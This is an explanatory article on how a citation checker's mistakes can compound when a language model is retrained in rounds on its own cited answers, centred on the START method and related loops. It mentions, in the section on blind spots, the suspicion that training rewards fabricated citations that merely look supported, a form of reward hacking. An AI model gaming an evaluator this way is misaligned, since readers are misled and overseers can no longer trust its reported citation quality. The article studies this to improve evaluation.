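# How a citation checker's errors can compound when a model is retrained on its own cited answers

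## How a model is trained in rounds on its own cited answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question from a set of documents and cite the document each sentence is based on. These citations let readers check the answer against its sources, and the search products Bing Chat and Perplexity had adopted the format by 2023. Models need training to cite reliably, and that training requires examples of well-cited answers. Human work on these examples is expensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about one dollar for each human judgement of whether a reference supports an answer.

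Developers have therefore turned to cheaper training examples, which the model writes itself. A second model checks whether the cited documents support each answer, and the developers retrain the first model on the answers that pass. They then repeat the procedure with the retrained model. In each round, however, the second model can pass an answer by mistake, and the first model is then trained on that answer as a good example.

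### What it means for a passage to support a sentence

Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a search returns two passages. Passage A is a Wikipedia passage used in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). It gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his solo debut, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. Passage B, invented for this example, reads: "*Wonderwall Music* is the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*. George Harrison recorded it in London and Bombay." A cited answer could be: "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out [A]."

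Passage A does not state Harrison's age at the time, so a reader has to work it out by subtracting one date from the other. Rashkin and colleagues still count the sentence as attributable, because their test is whether a generic hearer would affirm the statement "According to A, George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Similarly, a passage *supports* a statement when a careful reader could conclude the whole statement from the passage. A passage can therefore support a false statement, as passage A would if it had the birth date wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

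Some cases are borderline. Rashkin and colleagues describe a text that lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and a sentence giving the length of the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Now take the sentence "George Harrison recorded most of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay [B]." Passage B establishes that he recorded in Bombay, but not how much of the album he recorded there. This is *partial support*, because the passage establishes some of the sentence's content but not all of it. The sentence and the passage also have *topical overlap*, which means they share a subject and vocabulary. They would overlap in this way whether or not the passage supported the sentence.

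### How a model for textual entailment becomes a checker

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs for this task. They showed workers a photo caption and asked them to write three more, one that must also be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", these could be "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). A model trained on enough such pairs learns to label new pairs.

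A citation check works the same way, with the passage as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. Entailment counts as support, and the other two labels count as no support. Yue and colleagues apply the same three-way split directly to citations. In one of their examples, an answer put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% but cited a page that gave 3.81%, which is a contradiction. In another, an answer put the top petrol price in California at $6.34 a gallon but cited an article on the national average, which could neither confirm nor refute the figure.

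The neutral label is also the one people agree on least. When Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label the same pairs, agreement beyond chance (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. A sentence that claims slightly more than its passage supports is on the border between entailment and neutral.

A *checker* is the automatic model that decides whether a cited passage supports a statement. Papers also call it a verifier, a judge or an NLI model. *TRUE* (2022) compared twelve automatic methods on eleven datasets and found NLI models among the best. The leading NLI model had an average score of 81.5, which means that, given one faithful text and one unfaithful text, it ranks the faithful one higher about 81.5% of the time. Guessing would score 50. The three best methods all did worse when the source text was longer than about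 200 words.

The most important checker for citation training comes from ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It is an 11-billion-parameter NLI model trained on six datasets, including the one by Bowman and colleagues. It outputs 1 for entailment and 0 for everything else, so it has no separate output for partial support. Gao and colleagues knew of no model that could recognise partial support, and they got poor results when they prompted ChatGPT to do it.

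A checker makes a *false accept* when it passes a citation that does not fully support its statement, and a *false reject* when it fails a citation that does. Gao and colleagues compared their checker with human raters and found that the two agreed on 85.1% of statements. The checker caught 82.3% of the statements that the raters judged insufficiently supported, so it let through roughly 18 in every 100. Of the statements it flagged, 84.2% were insufficiently supported and the rest were false rejects. These figures come from models not trained against the checker, and it isn't obvious that they would hold after such training.

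### Scoring a whole answer

ALCE turns the checker's verdicts into two scores. For *citation recall*, a statement gets 1 if the checker judges that its cited passages, taken together, entail it, and 0 otherwise, including when it cites nothing. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* scores each citation 1 or 0. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement and the statement's other citations together do. A citation gets 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average over its citations. Here is a three-sentence answer from passages A and B, scored by a checker that makes no mistakes.

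| Sentence | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* [A][B]. | 1 | A only |
| George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the album was a film soundtrack [A][B]. | 1 | A and B |
| George Harrison recorded most of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay [B]. | 0 | none |

Passage A supports the first sentence by itself, so the citation to B is irrelevant. The second sentence needs both passages because neither gives both the age and the soundtrack. Recall is 2 out of 3, or 66.7%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

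ALCE reports the two numbers separately. Later work, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combines them into *citation F1*, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the Harrison answer this gives 63.2%. If the checker makes one false accept, on the Bombay sentence, recall rises to 100%, precision to 80% and F1 to 88.9%, even though the answer is unchanged.

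*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an F1 of 59.7 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with recall of 61.4 and precision of 58.1. A much smaller model that added citations to the same responses had almost the same F1, 59.8, but lower recall (54.8) and higher precision (65.9). Models with similar F1 scores can therefore have rather different precision and recall.

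The precision rule also counts a passage as irrelevant if it establishes only part of a statement and two other cited passages establish all of it, although a human reader might find the extra passage useful. A poor answer can still get a high citation score. Gao and colleagues showed that copying out the top search result and citing it scores 99.4 on both measures, though the text reads badly and covers less of the question. A training loop therefore usually needs to measure completeness as well as citation quality.

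### One round of the loop

A *round* is one pass of generating, checking and retraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general recipe. Developers pick a set of questions and have the model write several answers to each, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A scoring model rates the answers. The developers then use a rule, called the *gate*, to choose which answers enter the next training set, and train the model on those. In a citation loop, the checker supplies all or a large part of the score.

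Even without training, selecting answers by the checker's score moves that score away from human judgement. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to their checker. They then asked human raters to judge the results on two question sets, ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) and ELI5 (how and why questions from Reddit).

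| Citation recall | Checker, before | Checker, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.3 | 83.9 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| ELI5 | 52.8 | 63.0 | 50.8 | 59.7 |

Support did improve, but on ASQA the humans saw only about half the gain that the checker measured. The sample was small, so the exact fraction means little. One would expect humans to see a smaller gain, because choosing the top-scoring answer favours both well-supported answers and answers that the checker scored too high.

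In that experiment the error stopped there. *RewardBench 2* (2025) distinguishes picking the best of several answers at the moment of answering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, from *rejection sampling*, which uses the picked answers as training data. With rejection sampling, the model learns from whatever the gate let through by mistake.

Rejection sampling comes with more than one kind of gate. *RAFT* (2023) keeps the highest-scoring of K answers to each question, fine-tunes the current model on them and starts the next stage from the result. *Llama 2* (2023) documents the same practice in a major chat model, with the best sample for each prompt serving as the new gold standard. The version in *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on reasoning tasks, keeps every answer that passes a test of correctness. Its training objective is to maximise

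$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}(y)\,\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ a sampled answer, $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer, and $\mathbb{I}(y)$ is 1 if the answer passed and 0 if it failed. The formula contains no record of why an answer passed. If the checker falsely accepts the Bombay sentence, training raises its probability with the same weight as that of a sentence the passage fully supports.

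The other common way to use the scores is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It learns from pairs, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ to the same question, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

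Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of it, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. Each training step makes the better answer more likely and the worse answer less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the worse answer above the better one.

People normally label the pairs, and this works for citations too. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) trained five models on 1,206 pairs reflecting human preferences and obtained an average improvement of 5.76%. A checker's scores can also be used to sort answers into pairs. Rejection sampling leaves an answer that the checker falsely rejects out of the training set, whereas DPO can put it on the losing side of a pair and train the model away from it. If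 the model has come to favour the sound answer over the faulty one, DPO gives the mislabelled pair extra weight, because the model has the order wrong according to the checker's label.

*Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to citations in a loop called START, which uses the ALCE checker to select answers for training.

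### Random mistakes and blind spots

Suppose a checker accepts 18 of every 100 unsupported statements. If those 18 have nothing in common (one might contain a rare name, another an awkward clause), the model has no pattern to learn from them. They still do some harm, because sampling several answers to a question gives the checker several chances to accept a bad one. If all four answers to a question consist of one unsupported statement, and the checker's errors are independent, it accepts at least one of the four about 55% of the time.

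Or the 18 might all be of one sort, such as sentences that say "most" or "usually" when the cited passage has neither word. This is a *blind spot*, a kind of unsupported citation that the checker systematically accepts. The training set then contains a consistent pattern, and a model that learns it will write more such sentences in the next round, which the same checker will pass again. An 85.1% agreement with human raters is compatible with either case, so a checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its effect over repeated rounds of training.

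Selecting answers by rank doesn't necessarily keep a checker's bias out of the training data. RAFT uses rank instead of absolute score, and its developers hypothesised that this makes it more robust to noise and bias in the scores. That is plausible for a bias that raises every score equally, because the order stays the same. But a bias that raises the scores of one kind of answer moves those answers up the ranking, so they are more likely to be selected.

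A systematic error may shrink, persist or grow over the rounds. It could shrink if the gate favours fully supported answers strongly enough to crowd out the others. If faulty and sound answers pass at the same rate, selection alone does not change their proportions. The error could grow if faulty answers pass more often than sound ones, or if they are easier for the model to produce. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test a related suspicion that training on preferences may reward the appearance of support, because a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to any evaluator who does not look it up. In a citation loop, the passages are real and the checker reads them, so the remaining failures are subtler.

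The most obvious possible cause of the checker's errors is topical overlap, where it accepts a passage because it is about the same thing as the sentence. A second is *paraphrase laundering*, in which an unsupported statement's wording moves closer to the passage's from one version to the next until the checker accepts it, even though the passage supports it no better than before. A third is partial support, as in the Bombay sentence, where the passage supports most of the words and the unsupported one is easy to miss.

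## START: the procedure and the results of its three rounds

The citation loop took its current form in START (Self-Taught AttRibuTion), which Huang and colleagues presented in November 2024. They wanted to teach Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to cite sources without human labels or answers from a stronger model. A few months earlier, *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had described a related loop that alternated between generating cited answers, filtering them with a checker and retraining on the answers that passed. That loop started from four correctly cited examples, whereas START has the model write its own starting data and adds preference training.

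Huang and colleagues saw two obstacles. A weak model writes so few well-cited answers that it has almost nothing to learn from in the first round, so they added a warm-up stage. They also thought that fine-tuning on good answers alone mostly teaches a model what citations look like, such as where the brackets go, so they used DPO to help the model learn from bad answers too.

### A warm-up that works backwards

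Normally a system finds documents and then writes an answer from them. START's warm-up reverses the order. Huang and colleagues took 5,000 questions from an existing set of how and why questions and put the untrained Llama-2-13B through five steps for each one:

1. The model answers the question from memory, without any documents, in at most five statements.
2. It splits the answer into separate claims.
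3. The procedure sorts these claims into random groups, to imitate information scattered over several sources.
4. For each group, the model writes a titled document of about 100 words that elaborates on the claims. Documents written for other questions go into the set as distractors.
5. The procedure adds citations to the original answer, each pointing to the document that came from the claim in question.

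If asked where George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music*, the model might answer from memory that he recorded most of it in Bombay. It then writes a document around that claim, probably including the word "most", and cites it in the answer. The citation is sound, but only because the model wrote the document from the answer. Passage B from the earlier example, which mentions London and Bombay but gives no proportions, would not have supported the same claim.

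The wording of answer and document matches by construction, so near misses like the one in passage B should be rare in this data. The documents also tend to agree with the model's memory, because the same model wrote them. If the model later recalls a fact instead of reading it, the documents will often support it anyway, so the training data is a poor test of whether the model reads its sources.

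Huang and colleagues measured the quality of this data with the ALCE checker, which papers usually call TRUE after the study it came from. TRUE classified 92.3% of the statements as fully supported and found no irrelevant citation in 94.1% of them. For the warm-up, they trained the model on only a fifth of the data, for two epochs (passes through the data), so that it would keep producing varied answers in the next stage.

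### Three scores and a gate

The rounds then begin. For each question in the synthetic set, the model writes several new answers from the synthetic documents, and each answer gets three scores. *Attributability* is in effect the answer's citation recall:

$$\text{AttrScore} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \text{Entail}(\text{Docs}, \text{statement}_i)$$

Here $S$ is the number of statements, and Entail is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0.

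*Robustness* measures how far the distractors influence the answer. It compares the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ when it sees only the relevant documents $d_r$ with the probability when it sees the full set $D$:

$$\text{RobustScore} = \frac{p(y \mid x, d_r)}{p(y \mid x, D)}$$

Here $x$ is the question. A value of 1 means that the distractors made no difference.

*Comprehensiveness* is the fraction of the $C$ claims in the original from-memory answer that the new answer also contains:

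$$\text{CompreScore} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Entail}(\text{claim}_i, y)$$

The reward combines all three:

$$\text{Reward} = \mathbb{I}(\text{AttrScore}) \times \frac{\text{CompreScore}}{\text{RobustScore}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 only if AttrScore is exactly 1, so a single statement that fails the check reduces the whole answer's reward to zero. For example, an answer with five statements that covers every claim gets 0 if one statement is unsupported. An answer with three supported statements that covers 80% of the claims gets 0.8 if its robustness score is 1. Huang and colleagues also require a minimum comprehensiveness of 0.8. Longer answers have more chances to fail, so short answers tend to earn higher rewards unless the longer ones score high enough on comprehensiveness to make up for it.

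Dividing by the robustness score is slightly odd, because a score below 1 raises the reward even though it means the distractors made the answer more likely.

The highest-scoring answer to each question goes into the next training set, and the model trains on these answers for three epochs, followed by one epoch of DPO. In each DPO pair, the better answer is again the highest-scoring one, and the worse answer is either well supported but incomplete or complete but poorly supported. Huang and colleagues made no pairs for robustness because the model was already robust enough after fine-tuning.

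The procedure uses TRUE at almost every step. TRUE evaluates the synthetic data, determines which answers pass the gate, and scores citation quality on the test sets after training. It also scores correctness on ELI5, by checking whether an answer entails reference claims. Only the correctness scores on the other two test sets, ASQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning), come from simple matching against known answers. If TRUE wrongly accepts certain kinds of bad citations, they can enter the training data and then count as successes in the final results.

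### Results by round

The test questions come with real documents, from Wikipedia for ASQA and StrategyQA and from a large web collection for ELI5. In the table, answer recall on ASQA is the share of known short answers that appear in the model's answer, and claim recall on ELI5 is the share of reference claims that the model's answer entails.

| | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | StrategyQA citation F1 | ASQA answer recall | ELI5 claim recall | StrategyQA accuracy |
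|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.9 | 16.5 | 25.4 | 35.2 | 13.4 | 65.6 |
| After warm-up | 23.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 39.2 | 11.9 | 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 65.3 | 53.0 | 42.9 | 10.0 | 72.7 |
| Round 3 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 44.2 | 9.6 | 69.6 |

Citation F1 rose in every round on every test set, with most of the gain in round 1. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 25.13% over earlier methods, which is the mean of three relative gains. For StrategyQA, they left out a stronger baseline from the same results table, a copy of Llama-2-13B that had an F1 of 43.1 after training on answers from the larger model Mixtral-8x7B. Including it would lower the average gain to about 21%, which is still large.

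The warm-up alone produced worse citations than plain prompting. Training for longer on the synthetic data didn't help much. Huang and colleagues continued for up to ten epochs, and the model never caught up with one that had gone through a single round of the loop. They suggest that fine-tuning alone does not easily teach a model to combine several sources. The artificial documents may also be part of the reason.

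The synthetic documents were evidently much easier to cite than real ones. The pass rate, the share of sampled answers that got through the gate, was 42.5% in round 1, 90.2% in round 2 and 95.9% in round 3. The round 1 samples come from the model as it stood after the warm-up, so 42.5% of that model's answers on synthetic documents passed a gate that requires every statement to have support. On real documents, the same checker found support for only 23.2% of the model's individual statements on ASQA and for fewer than 10% on the other two sets.

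By round 3 the gate rejected only about 4% of answers, so selection depended more on the ranking among the accepted answers. The pass rate also stopped tracking performance on real documents. Between rounds 2 and 3, the pass rate rose by almost six points while citation recall on ELI5 fell from 65.6 to 62.4. The drop in recall isn't visible in the F1 score because citation precision rose from 65.1 to 69.1 in the same round.

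Correctness is more mixed. Answer recall on ASQA rose in each round, but claim recall on ELI5 fell in each round, and accuracy on StrategyQA fell after round 1. These declines are small. StrategyQA accuracy fell by 3.8 points, or about 19 of 490 questions, which could easily be chance. ELI5 claim recall fell by 1.7 points, or about 50 of the roughly 3,000 reference claims, but it had already fallen in the warm-up. By round 3, it was more than a quarter below the 13.4 achieved with prompting alone.

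### The loop without warm-up or preference training

Huang and colleagues also ran the loop without the warm-up, and again with fine-tuning but no DPO. Each cell gives the scores for rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| | Full START | No warm-up | No preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA citation F1 | 72.0, 78.5, 80.0 | 34.4, 54.6, 62.4 | 44.6, 52.2, 57.0 |
| ASQA answer recall | 42.2, 42.9, 44.2 | 35.7, 33.5, 28.6 | 40.6, 39.8, 40.7 |
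| ELI5 citation F1 | 48.9, 65.3, 65.6 | 14.4, 24.7, 42.2 | 16.9, 22.9, 25.7 |
| ELI5 claim recall | 11.3, 10.0, 9.6 | 12.1, 10.0, 6.4 | 12.9, 12.5, 11.9 |
| StrategyQA accuracy | 73.4, 72.7, 69.6 | 65.9, 69.0, 70.4 | 63.7, 65.7, 67.8 |

The run without warm-up shows most clearly that citation scores can rise while correctness falls. Over its three rounds, citation F1 on ASQA rose by 28 points while answer recall dropped by a fifth. On ELI5, citation F1 almost tripled while claim recall nearly halved.

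The likely cause is that only 3.24% of sampled answers passed the gate in round 1, against 42.5% with the warm-up. These few answers are unlikely to be typical of what the model can write, and they may well be the shortest or simplest. The model then trains on them and writes more answers like them, so the pass rate rises to 41.2% in round 2 and 83.8% in round 3. StrategyQA doesn't fit this account, because its accuracy went up. But that accuracy depends only on the opening "yes" or "no", so an answer can lose a lot of content and still be scored as correct.

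Without preference training (DPO), correctness hardly changed, with ASQA answer recall staying around 40 and ELI5 claim recall falling by one point. But citation F1 rose much less than in full START, ending 40 points lower on ELI5. DPO therefore accounts for most of the measured citation gain, and perhaps for some of the lost content. It also uses TRUE's verdicts more than any other step, since it trains on the rejected answers too.

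### Whether the citation gains are real

TRUE both selects START's training data and grades the result, which could inflate the score. Aly and colleagues tested this in their own loop, running it with four different checkers and grading every resulting model on ASQA with TRUE. With the three checkers other than TRUE, citation F1 was between 72.5 and 77.7, and the checkers that were more accurate on a standard benchmark produced better models. TRUE ranked only third of the four on that benchmark, but filtering with it gave an F1 of 81.9, roughly eight points above what the pattern of the other three would suggest. Aly and colleagues think the most likely reason is "model biases leaking through evaluation".

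This is direct evidence from citation training, although it comes from a reduced version of their method that kept only 32 filtered answers. Human raters didn't judge this variant, so the extra points could include some real improvement. The effect may also differ in size in START, which uses another base model and trains on other documents. Still, it would be surprising if the effect were absent from START's scores.

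START's human evaluation was more favourable. Two annotators read 30 answers from each of five systems, ten per test set, and judged whether the cited documents supported each statement fully, partially or not at all. They judged 76.2% of the final START model's statements fully supported, 18.3% partially supported and 5.5% unsupported. ChatGPT, used with prompting alone, came second with 68.5% fully supported.

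If training had taught the model to write unsupported statements that TRUE accepts, human raters should have found less support than TRUE did, but they found more. Citation recall for the round 3 model, as measured by TRUE and averaged over the three test sets, is about 66%. The same comparison is possible for three of the other systems: Self-RAG, which was trained on data written by GPT-4; FGR, which was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for good citations; and a copy of Llama-2-13B trained on answers from Llama-3-70B.

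| System | TRUE: average citation recall | Humans: full support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, round 3 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-70B copy | 39.2 | 54.6 | 15.4 |
| FGR | 52.0 | 58.4 | 6.4 |
| Self-RAG | 40.8 | 45.7 | 4.9 |

The human raters scored all four systems higher than TRUE did, and the gap for START was in the middle. This is weak evidence against the idea that START's scores are inflated and its citations are poor. TRUE graded more than 2,400 answers, but the humans read only 30 per system, so differences of a few points between systems mean little. FGR was also trained on automatic rewards, so it is a doubtful point of comparison.

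The evaluation also covers only the final model. Huang and colleagues report no human audit of rounds 1 and 2, which would be needed to measure drift from one round to the next. The published results are consistent with full support rising steadily to 76.2%, or with it peaking in round 2 and then slipping.

Huang and colleagues included a human evaluation partly because the NLI model "may not adequately detect cases of *partial support*". In START's answers, partial support made up about 77% of the statements that lacked full support, compared with between 51% and 71% for the other four systems evaluated, including ChatGPT. A checker that catches plain errors but misses partial ones would produce this pattern. But so would almost any method that improves citations, because the worst errors are usually the easiest to remove.

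Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that the NLI model's performance significantly affects the quality of START's output. They propose that future work look for signals of support inside the language model itself. They also warn that the synthetic data may not cover the range of real questions and that the rounds take a long time to run.

### Why answers may have become less complete

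The fall in claim recall on ELI5 could have several ordinary explanations, and doesn't by itself show that the checker's errors are compounding. Claim recall measures how much of a reference answer the model reproduces, so an answer can cite everything it says correctly and still score low because it leaves out most of the reference.

One possible explanation is answer length. Each additional statement is another chance to fail the gate, so the loop may have taught the model to write less. Answer lengths by round would settle this, but Huang and colleagues don't report them. The comprehensiveness score and half of the DPO pairs encourage the model to write more, and human raters gave START the highest comprehensiveness of the five systems, 4.6 out of 5. So this explanation fits the run without warm-up better than the full system.

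The model may also keep closer to the documents after training. Before training, it could answer an ELI5 question partly from memory and get credit for claims that none of the documents contained. The documents for ELI5 are often poor, because the search relies on simple keyword matching over a huge web collection. Aly and colleagues' loop, which they tested on ELI5 with the same search method, had this effect. Human raters scored its ELI5 answers at 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, against 4.13 for a model fine-tuned on only the four starting examples, even though the loop's citations were better (an F1 of 82.7 against 68.7). Aly and colleagues traced the loss to searches that had found little of use. On ASQA, where the search works better, the loop's answers were more informative. START's recall likewise rose on ASQA and fell on ELI5. Arguably, a citation system should keep to its documents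 in this way.

A third possibility is that rewarding citations makes answers worse in other ways. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning with only a citation reward. Its citation F1 improved by 56% on familiar material, but its answers were less complete in coverage and less consistent than those of the untrained model. The experiment was a single training run rather than a loop of several rounds. START does reward completeness, but only after an answer has passed the citation gate, and only on synthetic documents that contain everything the reference answer needs.

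More than one of these explanations could be true, and checker errors could also have had an effect. Telling them apart would require the length of the answers in each round and a human judgement of their citations.

### Later systems and the checkers they use

Research groups have since built other loops to improve citations or *faithfulness*, meaning that an answer keeps to the documents provided, whether or not it cites them. Most of these groups use one model to select the training data and another to grade the outcome.

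| System | Rounds | Citations? | Selects training data | Grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aly and colleagues, 2024 | Until the pass rate stops rising | Yes | AlignScore | TRUE, human raters |
| START, 2024 | 3 | Yes | TRUE | TRUE, human raters |
| SelfCite, 2025 | 3 | Yes | The model's own probabilities | GPT-4o |
| GenDiE, 2025 | 3 | No | The model's own probabilities, reference answers | TRUE, AlignScore, answer matching |
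| REFO, 2026 | 5 | No | HHEM-2.1-Open | Answer matching, word overlap |

AlignScore and HHEM-2.1-Open are checkers like TRUE but were trained differently. Aly and colleagues used AlignScore for their main experiments, noting that it differs from the grading model in architecture and training data. Most of the improvement in their runs came in the first three rounds, after which citation F1 levelled off. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own probabilities as the reward instead of an outside checker. Its gains also came early, with the largest in the first round.

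GenDiE comes closest to a controlled comparison of checkers over successive rounds. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write faithful answers sentence by sentence. The model scores each sentence by the probability it assigns to that sentence given the documents, and it learns from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring sentences. From the start of round 2, one copy of the model kept using its own scores, while another used TRUE's scores for the same sentences.

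| ASQA | TRUE score | AlignScore | Answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 63.0 | 70.2 | 43.1 |
| Round 2, own scores | 68.2 | 73.1 | 43.6 |
| Round 2, TRUE's scores | 70.3 | 73.8 | 42.3 |

Training on TRUE's scores gave a two-point advantage when measured with TRUE and less than one point when measured with AlignScore. Some of the advantage therefore seems to carry over to a second checker, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. Answer recall fell after training on TRUE's scores and rose slightly after training on the model's own. On a second test set, correctness rose for both copies. The differences are small and come from a single round, so they suggest but do not establish that the checker affects correctness.

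In one variant of GenDiE, the model scored whole answers instead of single sentences, and its faithfulness on ASQA got worse from round to round. It ended slightly below a model with ordinary fine-tuning according to both TRUE and AlignScore. The decline was visible because these graders had played no part in choosing the training data. Li and colleagues explain that a long answer mixes faithful and unfaithful sentences, which makes a single score unreliable. In their example, the model correctly gives the release date of the first iPhone and then adds praise for the device that appears nowhere in the passages. The result doesn't transfer directly to START, which also accepts or rejects whole answers but checks them statement by statement with an NLI checker, whereas this variant selected answers by the model's own probability.

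*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five rounds, more than START or GenDiE. It first trained the model to prefer an answer written with access to the document over one written without it. Later pairs compared the current model's answer with the previous model's, and a pair was used only if HHEM-2.1-Open scored the newer answer higher by a set margin. With Llama-3-8B, the score on a test where the documents contradict what the model remembers rose from 73.5% to 90.1%. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of decline over the five rounds. Their measures share no errors with HHEM-2.1-Open, which is an advantage over START. But most of their tests count an answer as correct if it contains the expected phrase, so a growing number of partly supported sentences around that phrase would not affect the result.

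Other designs score partial support differently. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for models that write long research answers, with a language model as judge. The judge gives a claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and an uncited claim loses its point only if it needed a citation. In START, the sentence about Bombay disqualifies the whole answer if TRUE accounts for the word "most" and passes as fully supported if it doesn't. With half points, a mistake about such a sentence changes the reward a little instead of deciding whether the whole answer counts.

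## What citation checkers wrongly accept and wrongly reject

In START, TRUE decides which answers the model trains on, so TRUE's mistakes can affect what the model learns. TRUE's error rate depends heavily on the material. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran TRUE on seven existing collections of cited answers with human labels, taking equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements from each. They reported each type of error as a share of all statements. This table doubles their figures to show the share of unsupported statements that TRUE wrongly accepted and the share of supported statements that it wrongly rejected.

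| Collection | Content | Unsupported statements accepted | Supported statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | Long answers to how and why questions | 2% | 36% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | Answers from Bing's chatbot | 5% | 41% |
| BEGIN | Replies in dialogues | 10% | 17% |
| AttributedQA | Answers to factual questions | 16% | 14% |
| HAGRID | Answers to information-seeking questions | 29% | 14% |
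| Stanford-GenSearch | Answers from generative search engines | 32% | 31% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 36% | 55% |

Some of the collections are small. LFQA has only 168 statements, so the 2% in the first row comes from two false accepts. Still, the range is wide, and the roughly 18% that Gao and colleagues measured on ALCE lies in the middle. A developer with a new set of questions can't assume any of these figures will apply. The table also doesn't show whether TRUE's false accepts are random or form a blind spot.

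### Topical overlap

According to passage B from the Harrison example, George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music*, the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*, in London and Bombay. Suppose an answer cites the passage for this statement:

> The film *Wonderwall* takes place in London and Bombay [B].

Suppose an answer says that a film is set in two cities, and it cites a passage that mentions the film and both cities but doesn't say where the film is set. A checker that responds to shared names and words may accept the citation.

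NLI models have a history of this error. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) presented HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, to test whether models rely on that overlap to judge entailment. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. According to *SesameBERT* (2019), the language model BERT did well on MNLI, a large NLI collection, but poorly on HANS. This is probably because MNLI contains too few pairs with high overlap and no entailment, so a model can do well in training by treating overlap as entailment.

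Adding such pairs to the training data helps with some types of counterexample more than others. In one HANS experiment, BERT was trained on most types but not on the one about doctors and presidents, and it got only 8% of that type right. It got 98% right on another type that was missing from its training data. These numbers don't apply directly to TRUE, because TRUE is much larger than BERT and learned from more varied data.

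*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well word matching finds supporting passages in scientific text. People had marked the supporting passage for each of 1,375 answers to questions about research papers. The task was to pick that passage from a list of candidates, where a random choice would be right 3% of the time. The study compared BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, with Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate language model in the test.

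| Word overlap between answer and correct passage | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Lower half | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.299 | 0.529 |

Matching words works as well as the language model when the answer and the passage share many words, and the model is better only when they share few. Picking a passage from a list is a different task from deciding whether a passage supports a statement, so these results don't measure a checker's accuracy. They do suggest that examples with high word overlap are a poor test of whether a model reads for meaning.

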